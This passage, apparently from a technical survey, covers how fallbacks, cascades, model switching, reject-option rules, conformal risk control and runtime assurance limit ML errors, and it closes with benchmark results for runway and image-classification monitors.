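4. Otherwise, a stronger model answers the same input.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per request, the strong one costs 10, and the system passes 30% of requests on to the strong model. Ignoring the cost of the check, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per request, compared with 10 for using the strong model for every request. The saving disappears if the system passes on 90% of requests. The hard requests also take longest, because they wait for both models.

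Kerschke and colleagues describe a forerunner of the cascade called an algorithm schedule, which runs several algorithms one after another, each with a time limit. Some selectors begin with a short schedule to solve the easy instances before they calculate any features. An algorithm that runs out of time has clearly failed, but a language model can finish quickly with a wrong answer, so a cascade depends on its monitor to detect errors. Any wrong answer the monitor accepts becomes the final output, however good the stronger model is.

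### Switching to a fallback

A cascade usually starts with the cheaper model to save money. In a safety system, the main model is normally the one that designers want to use, and the fallback takes over only when something seems wrong:

1. A monitor checks the input, the model's internal values or its answer.
2. If the monitor accepts, the system uses the main model's answer.
3. If the monitor rejects, the system discards the answer, or never runs the model, and calls the fallback.

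Whether the switch reduces errors depends on how the fallback does on the rejected inputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the model was wrong on 100. The monitor rejected 150 answers, 60 wrong and 90 right, and let 40 errors through. If the fallback is wrong on a fraction e of the rejected inputs, then

total errors = 40 + 150e.

A fallback that is wrong on 20% of them makes 30 errors, for a total of 70. One that is wrong on half makes 75 errors, for a total of 115, so the system does worse than it would have done with no monitor at all. The break-even point is where the total equals the original 100:

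40 + 150e = 100, so e = 60/150 = 40%.

The break-even rate equals the main model's error rate on the rejected inputs. In the monitor's metrics, it is SG/(SG + AC), or 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4.

The fallback's average accuracy does not settle the matter, because the monitor does not send it average inputs. The table compares two hypothetical fallbacks.

| Fallback | Errors if it answered all 1,000 inputs | Errors on the 150 rejected inputs | Errors when it backs up the main model |
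|---|---|---|---|
| Similar neural network | 100 | 75 | 115 |
| Simple radar-based program | 250 | 30 | 70 |

The neural network is wrong on 10% of all inputs, but it is wrong on half of those it receives as a backup, perhaps because its training data also lacked fog. The radar program is the better backup even though it is wrong on 25% of all inputs. To find this out, engineers have to run each candidate on many inputs that the monitor rejected and for which they know the right answers. With 150 inputs, an observed error rate of 35% has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be above or below the break-even rate.

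A stricter threshold requires a more accurate fallback. The strict setting in the earlier table rejected 350 answers, 80 of them wrong, so the break-even rate falls to 23%. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one rejects 200 more answers, only 20 of them wrong, so the move helps only if the fallback is wrong on fewer than 10% of those additional inputs.

These sums count every error equally and apply only when the fallback gives an answer. When the fallback is to break off a landing, there is no second answer to mark right or wrong. Engineers instead have to compare the risk and delay of another landing attempt with the risk of using the rejected position estimate.

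### Replacing a model whose performance has dropped

A system can also keep one model in service until another starts to do better, then replace it. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) does this with a multi-armed bandit, a method named after a gambler who must divide money between trying different slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the one that has paid best.

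In their method, the machines are models and a payout is a successful test. Each model has two numbers, α and β, which rise with its successes and failures and define a probability distribution, called a Beta distribution, for its true success rate. The process works as follows:

1. When an input arrives, draw one random value from each model's distribution.
2. Test the model with the highest value. Add 1 to its α if it passes and 1 to its β if it fails.
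3. Repeat until the evidence is strong enough to close the evaluation window. By default, this means that in 95% of simulated draws, the leading model falls short of the best by less than 1%.
4. Rank the models by α/(α + β) and put the top one into service for the next window.
5. Shrink every α and β by a chosen factor, so that old results count for less, and begin again.

Drawing at random, known as Thompson sampling, gives little-tested models more tests because their wide distributions sometimes produce the highest value. In one example, a model ends a window with α = 110 and β = 2, a score of 0.98. With a memory of 10%, it starts the next window with α = 11 and β = 1, the minimum the method allows for either number. The model keeps its lead, but a run of failures can now overturn it much faster.

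A model can also get worse partway through a window, so the method compares the serving model's estimated success rate with the best model's. If the average shortfall exceeds a threshold, the method switches early to the second-ranked model.

Anisetti and colleagues tested the method on five models that estimate bail, using records from Connecticut's Department of Correction. They tracked fairness rather than accuracy by varying only the gender and race in each record. A model passed if its bail estimates varied little. The test doesn't require knowing the correct bail, so a system can run it continuously. The method changed the serving model an average of 34 times per experiment with a memory of 5%, and 16 times with a memory of 25%. With the longer memory, its choices also differed more from those of a version that considered only the latest window. In 89% of early switches, the method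 would have replaced the model at the end of the window anyway, so the early alarm usually matched the method's own later ranking. This result doesn't show that defendants would have received fairer bail.

To track accuracy instead, a system needs correct answers, which may be expensive or arrive late. In *Contextual Active Model Selection*, Liu, Xia and colleagues propose a method that requests only some of them. It weights several selection rules, including rules that always use the same model, and lowers the weight of rules that lead to errors. It is more likely to request the correct answer when the models disagree, but it sometimes does so when they agree. Unlike the bail system, it can choose a different model for each input.

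### Voting and mixture-of-experts models

Voting combines the answers of several models, whereas selection uses the answer of one. If two of three detectors fail in fog and return the same wrong box, a majority vote returns that box, while a good selector would use the third detector. When errors are largely independent, though, voting can correct them without anyone knowing which model to trust. CSIRO also describes a stricter arrangement that accepts a result only if all the models agree. This arrangement acts as a disagreement monitor, and it still needs a fallback for inputs on which the models differ.

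Some methods mix voting and selection. One version of dynamic selection keeps every classifier that was right on all the neighbouring examples and combines their answers. Kerschke and colleagues describe a similar compromise in which a selector picks several algorithms to run in parallel. This limits the damage from a poor choice but takes more computation.

A mixture-of-experts language model counts as one model for the purposes of selection, because its "experts" are blocks inside a single neural network. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a small gating function activates only a few of the blocks. Developers normally train the blocks and the gate together, and each block produces intermediate numbers that mean nothing on their own. If a monitor rejects the network's answer, the system therefore cannot get another answer from a different expert.

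### Routing by severity

If all errors are equally harmful, the selector should choose the model with the lowest chance of error. Otherwise, it should also consider how much harm an error would do. Abbas and colleagues contrast a request to rewrite a meeting note with one to act on a customer's account. A bad rewrite wastes a minute, while an unauthorised action may be impossible to undo.

Suppose a small model has a 10% chance of spoiling the note, which would cost $0.50, and a 2% chance of mishandling the account, which would cost $200. The expected losses are 5 cents and $4. If a stronger model halves both chances and costs 3 cents more per request, it reduces the expected loss by $2 on the account but by only 2.5 cents on the note, which is less than the extra cost. A router based only on the likelihood of error would have sent the note to the stronger model and the account to the weaker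 one.

Some harms, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, cannot defensibly be given a price. For these, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability, which the system must not exceed however much money doing so would save. They argue that the limit should hold for each affected group as well as on average. They also want the system to be able to escalate after a model has answered, for example when its sources conflict, because a request can turn out to be riskier than it looked.

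Abbas and colleagues propose their framework without experiments, and it needs a router that can recognise severe cases. A router can be accurate on average and still send the few dangerous requests to the weakest model. The losses and limits are also judgements, and an operator who sets them alone has a reason to understate the losses and allow a high probability of failure. Abbas and colleagues recommend publishing both, and counting harm to users and third parties as well as the operator's own losses.

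### The costs of selection

Selecting a model adds delay even when the selector chooses well, because it needs time to calculate its features and a cascade may run two models in turn. The delay can be much longer if the fallback is a person. Human review also takes staff time. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 15% of them to reviewers needs 1,500 reviews, which take 75 hours at three minutes each. Review can also make a model with a lower price more expensive overall. If a model that costs 1 cent per request sends 10% of its answers to a $2 review, the average cost is 21 cents per request. A model that costs 5 cents but sends only 2% of its answers to the same review averages 9 cents.

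Each additional model needs its own development and testing, and CSIRO describes the development effort as proportional to the number of models. The selector is one more component that can fail. Retraining a model changes where it succeeds, so engineers have to rebuild the selector's record of that model's performance. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its computing limit may respond to heavy demand by switching off a checker.

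Switching also makes a system less predictable. Two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and go to models that behave differently, so a user who rephrases a question may get a contradictory answer. Anisetti and colleagues cite this kind of fluctuation as a reason not to choose a new model for every input. A longer memory or a wider margin before switching makes behaviour steadier but leaves a deteriorating model in service for longer.

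## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

The break-even calculations for a fallback used measured error rates. Before release, engineers must choose a rejection rule without knowing those rates exactly, and a regulator may ask how many errors will get through. Several theorems help, but they guarantee different things, and a deployed system can violate the assumptions of any of them.

### When rejecting costs less than answering

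Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, compares two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d. If p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer to input x, the model's best answer is wrong with probability 1 − max_y p(y | x), which is also its expected cost. The system should therefore reject when

1 − max_y p(y | x) > d.

With d = 0.2, it should accept an answer with an 85% chance of being right, since the expected loss is 0.15, and reject one with a 70% chance, since the expected loss is 0.3.

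The rule minimises cost only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose a model reports 94% confidence on an image where its true chance of being right is 70%. The system accepts the answer at an expected cost of 0.30, when rejecting it would have cost 0.20. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice, so engineers use estimates such as a neural network's own outputs, which are often too high. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier whose average confidence on 1,000 held-out images was 98.1%, although it was right on only 92.4% of them.

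Some errors in the probabilities are harmless. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on. With d = 0.2, 88% and 96% are on the same side, so mistaking one for the other doesn't change the decision.

It can also be hard to put a number on d, for example when an error injures someone and a rejection causes a delay. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two goals that do not require d. A designer can accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target, or minimise that error rate while accepting at least a given share of inputs. They prove that the best rule for either goal has the same form as Chow's, which accepts the inputs with the lowest chance of error, up to a cut-off. A monitor's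 score therefore only has to rank inputs by their chance of error, and engineers can choose the cut-off from data.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same d for every rejection, but a fallback is better on some inputs than on others. Learning to defer takes this into account by training the model and the handover rule together, using records of what an expert answered on the same cases. If h(x) is the model's answer, M the expert's and Y the right one, training aims to minimise the errors of the whole system:

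P(model answers and h(x) ≠ Y) + P(expert answers and M ≠ Y).

The best rule is to hand an input to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right about it. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a scan and the doctor has an 80% chance, the doctor should answer. If the doctor's chance is 50%, the model should answer. Chow's rule would treat both scans the same way because it depends only on the model's confidence.

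Developers cannot easily train a network on the error count itself, because a small change to the network usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to adjust. They use a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the classifier one extra output, which means "hand over". If q_y is the softmax output for the right class and q_⊥ the output for handing over, the loss on a training example is

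−log q_y − 1[M = Y] log q_⊥,

where 1[M = Y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the class probabilities and to the expert's chance of being right. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time. These four numbers add up to 1.8, so the ideal outputs are 0.33, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.44. The last is the largest, and the system correctly hands over.

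Researchers call such a loss consistent because minimising it perfectly, over every possible function, also minimises the system's errors. This result assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. It does not give an error rate for a network trained on 5,000 scans, and a network too simple to represent the ideal outputs may hand over the wrong cases even after perfect training. The result also assumes that experts perform in use as they did in the training records. A doctor who used to read every scan may perform differently when given only the hard ones, perhaps under more time pressure.

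### A bound on the errors that get through

Engineers can put an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers without correct probabilities or even a good score. They first fix the model and the acceptance rule, then collect a separate set of cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and count the errors among the cases the rule accepts.

Suppose the rule accepts n calibration cases and all n answers are right. If the cases are independent draws from the same population as future inputs, the earlier calculation for the runway test set applies here too. The 95% upper bound U on the error rate among accepted answers is the rate at which n right answers in a row would have only a 5% chance:

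(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 3,000 accepted cases and no errors, the bound is about 0.1%. A single error among the 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%. Supporting a claim of one error in a million would take three million accepted cases without a mistake. Only accepted cases count towards n, so a monitor that accepts 60% of inputs needs 5,000 labelled cases to yield 3,000.

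The 95% refers to the procedure. If many teams each drew their own calibration set, at most 5% of them would calculate a bound below the true error rate. When the rule accepts k errors, U is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n and δ is the accepted chance of being misled, here 0.05. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this exact bound to deep networks. A bad score doesn't invalidate it. The rule simply has to reject more inputs to reach the same error rate.

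### Choosing the threshold on the calibration data

The bound no longer holds if engineers try many thresholds on the calibration set and keep the one that looks best, because that threshold may have passed by chance. Suppose 100 thresholds all have true error rates just above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, so the real probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

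The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of rules N. With no errors in n cases, the bound becomes roughly ln(N/δ)/n. For 100 rules, the bound is 7.6/n, so 3,000 error-free cases give a bound of 0.25% instead of 0.1%.

Gogulapati applied the correction to 315 rules, which combined five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. One rule, based on the entropy of the class probabilities, accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and the network misclassified 15 of those (1.8%). The 95% bound on the error rate would have been about 2.7% if this had been the only rule. The corrected bound was 4.03%, which still met the 5% target. On 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.8%, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. With only 250 calibration images, the entropy score could still meet the target while accepting about 71% of test images, but a score based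 on distance in feature space could not meet it at any threshold. These results come from one network, trained once on one dataset.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, which halves the range of candidate thresholds at each step. With about 5,000 calibration cases, the search takes 13 steps, so they divide δ by 13. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, their rule accepted 78.6% of test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those it accepted. One weakness of their proof sketch is that it applies the bound for a fixed rule at every step, although the search chooses each later threshold after counting errors in the same data.

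*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that avoids this difficulty. Engineers list the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to loose, then test each one at the full δ and stop at the first that fails. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ need not be divided among the tests. The order still matters, because a very strict threshold may accept too few cases to pass. Twenty clean cases support a bound of only 14%, so if the target were 1%, a list that began with a threshold accepting twenty cases would stop at once.

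### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control guarantees an average, and it can need fewer calibration cases. Let λ be the strictness of the monitor and L_i(λ) the loss on calibration case i, which can be at most B. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases and α is the target. They prove that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The term B/(n + 1) treats the next case as if it will have the worst possible loss.

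This method applies to residual hazard if the loss is 1 when the model is wrong and the monitor accepts, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the condition becomes (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, where k is the number of errors the monitor accepts. The engineer can therefore choose the loosest threshold that keeps k at or below 19.

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The loss must also never rise as the monitor becomes stricter. Residual hazard meets this condition, because rejecting more answers cannot let more errors through.

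A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted answers. If a monitor accepts ten answers and one is wrong, the rate is 10%. If a stricter threshold rejects two of the correct answers, the rate rises to 12.5%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes the same problem for language models. The error rate among accepted answers can also be much higher than the residual hazard, which is the share of all inputs that lead to an accepted wrong answer. A monitor that accepts only 5% of inputs meets a 2% target for residual hazard even if 40% of the answers it accepts are wrong, because 40% of 5% is 2%.

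For losses that can rise and fall, the standard method can miss its target by almost any amount. Recent work recovers weaker guarantees. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, considers the rule that picks the loosest threshold whose observed error rate among accepted answers is at most α. He proves that the accuracy of accepted answers is at least

1 − α − 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1).

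Here K is the furthest that removing a single case can move the chosen threshold along the ranked list of cases. With α = 5%, 999 calibration cases and an average K of 5, the guaranteed accuracy is about 94% rather than 95%. If the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the list, K can be much larger and the guarantee much weaker. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds that approximate control is possible when the calibration set is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds.

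The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), but an operator normally calibrates only once. In *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators* (2026), Ibrahim, Burger and Jonathan calculate that with 624 calibration cases, a 90% target and a continuous score, the success rate after a single calibration typically falls between 87.6% and 92.3%. Their selector, which decides how large a network to use for a physics calculation, fell below 90% in six of eight settings for one family of networks, with a low of 87.3%. One unlucky calibration set would produce shortfalls of about that size. *Learn then Test* gives the operator more assurance, because its 95% confidence applies to the particular threshold that the operator will use.

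### When future inputs differ from the calibration data

All these statistical guarantees require future inputs to resemble the calibration data. Suppose 5% of the images a runway monitor accepts during calibration are foggy, and the detector is wrong on 20% of those but on only 1% of the clear ones. The overall error rate is 1.95%. If fog makes up 40% of accepted images the following winter, the rate rises to 8.6%, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. Even before winter, the error rate for an aircraft landing in fog was 20%. Calibrating separately for foggy and clear images would address this, provided engineers define the groups in advance and have enough images in each.

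The independence assumption can also fail. If the runway detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole runway at a time, its 2,212 test images count as closer to 79 independent cases, one for each runway, and a perfect score would support an upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate.

Weighted calibration can correct for some shifts. It weights each calibration case by how common such inputs are in use, divided by how common they are in the calibration set. In the winter example, each foggy case gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each clear case 0.60/0.95 = 0.63, and the weighted error rate is the correct 8.6%. The estimate is less precise because a few foggy cases now have much of the weight. By a common measure, 1,000 cases weighted this way give about as much precision as 280 unweighted ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the method is valid when engineers know or can estimate the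 weights and only the mix of inputs has changed. It cannot provide information about fog if the calibration set has no foggy cases, and it cannot correct for changes in the right answers for the same inputs. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are not exchangeable.

Online methods adjust the threshold during use. In a version for monitors, the system tightens its threshold by γ(1 − α) whenever it is found to have accepted a wrong answer, and loosens it by γα after every other input. With α = 2% and a step size γ of 0.05, one missed error tightens the threshold by 0.049, and 49 other inputs loosen it by the same amount. Missed errors therefore settle at one in 50 inputs over the long run, however the inputs change, as long as the strictest setting rejects everything. The system must receive feedback soon afterwards on whether each accepted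 answer was right, which is realistic for a weather forecast but less so for a diagnosis. Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, most of the errors could still occur in the first foggy week.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Placing an OOD detector in front of the model, so that only familiar inputs reach it, does not restore the guarantee in general, because no detector trained only on familiar data can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose two airports have identical training images, with brightness ranging from 0 to 1. At the first, all unfamiliar images are brighter than 1. At the second, they lie between 0.5 and 1, where they outnumber the familiar ones. A detector that uses brightness should accept images between 0.5 and 1 at the first airport and reject them at the second. But because the training data are the same, it learns the same rule for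 both and is wrong at one of them, however many training images are collected.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove general results about whether a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They call the task learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector approaches the best performance available to its type of model, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. No non-trivial type of detector can achieve this without some restriction on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It can still be impossible when the two distributions never overlap, because unfamiliar inputs may fall into gaps left by a finite training set. The paper also proves that detection is learnable under some restrictions, for instance when the number of possible inputs is finite, the distributions do not overlap and the type of detector is flexible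 enough.

These theorems rule out a general claim that a detector will recognise any kind of input it has not seen, unless there is some restriction on which inputs might arrive. Engineers can still build a detector for a specific condition, such as fog, and test it on that condition.

### Runtime assurance

For machines that move, engineers can obtain a safety guarantee that does not depend on how well the learned component performs. They use runtime assurance, which lets an unverified controller act only while a verified backup could still keep the system safe. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The controller stays unverified because of its size. Methods that prove approximate bounds can handle networks with about 10,000 hidden units, while networks in real systems have millions, as Bensalem,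 Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. Let R be the set of states in S from which the backup can keep the system in S indefinitely, without ever leaving R. At each decision time, the switch does the following:

1. It measures the current state.
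2. It calculates every state the system could reach before the next decision, for any command the unverified controller might give.
3. If all of these lie in R, the unverified controller keeps control.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The invariant is that the system is always in R. It holds at the start if the system begins in R. After that, either the check has confirmed that the unverified controller cannot take the system out of R before the next decision, or the backup is in control and by definition keeps the system in R. The invariant therefore holds even if the unverified controller sends random commands.

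For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, with a backup controller that brakes at 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch decides every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next decision. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The unverified controller can therefore keep control only while the gap is at least 43.2 metres.

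The proof rests on four things that engineers have to trust:

- **The dynamics model.** If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. Switching at 43 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.
- **The sensors.** Engineers can allow for a distance sensor that is up to 2 metres out by adding 2 metres to the limit, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether.
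- **The switch.** It has to finish its calculation on time, and its own software must be correct.
- **The backup.** It must brake when told to, and braking must be safe. If the definition of S leaves out the traffic behind, the backup can keep its guarantee and still cause a collision.

Runtime assurance assumes that its sensors can be trusted, which limits what it can do for perception. A switch meant to guard against errors in the runway detector can't rely on that detector for the aircraft's position, so it needs an independent source. Many language-model tasks have no suitable R. For example, nobody has a model of how a reader will act on a wrong medical answer, or a backup that can reliably undo the result.

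### Checks that fail together

Designers often add a second check, hoping it will catch what the first misses. If each check misses 10% of the model's errors and the checks fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But checks can tend to miss the same errors, just as models in an ensemble can tend to make the same errors, and then both checks miss more than 1%.

A single condition that makes both checks less reliable can remove most of the benefit of using two. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors, 100 in fog and 900 in clear weather. Each check misses 91% of the errors in fog and 1% of those in clear weather, so it misses 91 + 9 = 100 errors, or 10%. If the checks fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss 100 × 0.91² ≈ 83 errors in fog and 900 × 0.01² ≈ 0.1 in clear weather. Together they miss about 8.3% of the errors, roughly eight times the 1% obtained by multiplying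 their overall miss rates.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Learned components that share training data have a more obvious reason to fail together. A monitor that reads the model's internal values is even more vulnerable to shared failures. If the model represents a foggy motorway in the same way as a clear runway, the monitor won't detect anything unusual.

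Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a proof about a whole system can rely on each component's average error rate only if the components' failures are unrelated. Otherwise the proof needs a statement about each component's error on the particular input. Measuring the combination directly is more practical. To show with 95% confidence that two checks together miss less than about 1% of a model's errors, engineers need to test them on around 300 of those errors and find that every one is caught. Collecting 300 errors takes about 3,000 labelled cases if the model is wrong on 10% of inputs, but 300,000 if it is wrong on 0.1%.

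## Benchmark experiments on monitors

A benchmark tests a monitor on a fixed set of inputs with known answers, which lets researchers count the model errors the monitor catches and the correct answers it rejects. Any monitor that rejects enough inputs will catch some errors, so researchers need a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline is a monitor that rejects the same share of inputs at random.

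### The runway monitors on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues adapted YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained object detector, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They also report that it found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that implies errors on at least 21.9% of the images, so the 78.1% figure may come from a different confidence setting.

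They then added the three monitors described earlier: the ODD monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude; the OOD monitor, which checks brightness and other image statistics; and the box monitor, which checks the detector's internal values. Together, the three gave a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311.

Out of 1,000 images, the detector is wrong on 202. The monitors reject 97 of those and another 311 that the detector got right, or 408 in total. The detector is wrong on 105 of the 592 images they accept. The monitors catch 48% of the errors, but the error rate falls only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among accepted ones.

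Rejecting 408 of the 1,000 images at random would leave about 120 errors, a residual hazard of 0.120. The three monitors therefore remove only about 15 more errors per 1,000 images than random rejection would. The table makes the same comparison for every combination. Dario and colleagues report the residual hazards, and the other columns are calculated from their figures.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Residual hazard | Residual hazard with random rejection | Errors among accepted images |
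|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.202 | 0.202 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 0.156 | 0.161 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 0.161 | 0.163 | 19.9% |
| Box | 10.6% | 0.162 | 0.181 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 34.9% | 0.127 | 0.132 | 19.5% |
| ODD and box | 27.7% | 0.127 | 0.146 | 17.6% |
| OOD and box | 27.3% | 0.131 | 0.147 | 18.0% |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.105 | 0.120 | 17.7% |

Only the box monitor is clearly better than chance on its own. It caught about 88 errors in the test set, while rejecting the same number of images at random would catch about 47 ± 6. The OOD monitor caught about 91, compared with 85 ± 7 expected by chance, and the ODD monitor caught 102, compared with 92 ± 8. Chance could explain the OOD and ODD results, especially as images of the same runway are not independent.

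Adding the OOD monitor to the other two helps very little on these images. It rejects another 13.1% of them, and the detector is wrong on 17.6% of the additional images it rejects, the same error rate as on the images the other two monitors accepted.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain, 0.097, is close to the sum of their separate gains, 0.127. This doesn't show that the monitors catch different kinds of error, because three independent monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates as these, would have a combined gain of 0.086 and separate gains adding up to 0.101.

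The paper acknowledges that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in a safety-critical system. By the break-even rule, a fallback used with all three monitors reduces the total number of errors only if it is wrong on fewer than 24% of the images they reject. The limit is 38% with the box monitor alone.

### The runway monitors on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 test images in 15 ways, using brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel) at three strengths each. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the alterations, and the team tested only the other two monitors. The table shows three of the 15 conditions next to the unaltered images.

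| Images | Detector wrong | OOD monitor rejects | Residual hazard with OOD monitor | Box monitor rejects | Residual hazard with box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 19.1% | 0.161 | 10.6% | 0.162 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.327 | 17.0% | 0.326 |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 0.012 | 17.0% | 0.213 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.000 | 13.2% | 0.769 |

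The OOD monitor rejects every image in five conditions, including the strongest noise. Under that noise it accepts no errors, but it also rejects the 18.4% of images that the detector got right. Rejecting everything is sensible when the detector is wrong that often. The monitor's behavior is harder to justify in strong fog, where it rejects 94.7% of images even though the detector is still right on 70.7%.

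The box monitor does worse than chance under strong noise. It catches errors on 4.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would catch errors on 10.8%. This is possibly because the noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, which leaves the monitor no box to check.

The two experiments suggest that the OOD monitor is better at detecting bad conditions than individual errors. Within a single condition, it often does no better than chance. In light fog, for example, it rejects 40% of the images, and the error rate among those it accepts is 25.5%, slightly above the 24.2% without a monitor. It is useful when noisy and ordinary images are mixed, because it rejects the noisy ones far more often.

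A monitor can detect a bad condition only if it measures a property that the condition changes. Medium frosted blur almost doubles the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejects hardly any more images than on ordinary data. The four properties it checks evidently stay within their usual limits for most of the blurred images.

### Recognising unfamiliar images and catching errors

Guérin and colleagues tested whether a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images also catches the model's errors. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained images from new classes, three contained ordinary images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered to fool the model. With two types of neural network, this made 54 scenarios.

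Even a simulated perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios with new classes. It did worse on altered and attacked images. On an equal mix of original CIFAR-10 photographs and ones brightened by a factor of 3, the level used in these scenarios, it would catch 88% of the errors, but only 45% of its alarms would be correct.

Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar images and again by how well they caught errors, and the two rankings differed. A box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct, which limits unusually high internal values before the monitor calculates its score, was clearest in the ranking by errors. An engineer who chooses a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar images could therefore reject the one that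 catches the most errors.

### Elaborate scores and the model's own confidence

If familiarity is a poor guide to errors, the obvious alternative is the model's highest class probability. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared this probability with more elaborate scores on six image collections. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

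The main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible threshold. A lower value is better. An AURC of 0.07 means an average error rate of 7%.

No elaborate score beat the model's own confidence across the full range of tests. The highest class probability, or its average over repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes. For a vision transformer, a common type of image network, tested on unseen varieties of the classes in CIFAR-100, the highest probability gave an average error rate of 7.0%, compared with 15.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. Methods designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection did best when the new images were unrelated to the original task. For a model trained on house numbers and tested with everyday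 objects mixed in, the Mahalanobis distance gave 4.9%, compared with 5.3% for the highest probability.

Results on one dataset can be a poor guide to results on another. ConfidNet adds a component to the classifier and trains it to estimate the probability that the classifier's answer is right. On images of tissue, it cut the average error rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, but on photographs from wildlife cameras it raised the rate from 6.2% to 14.3%.

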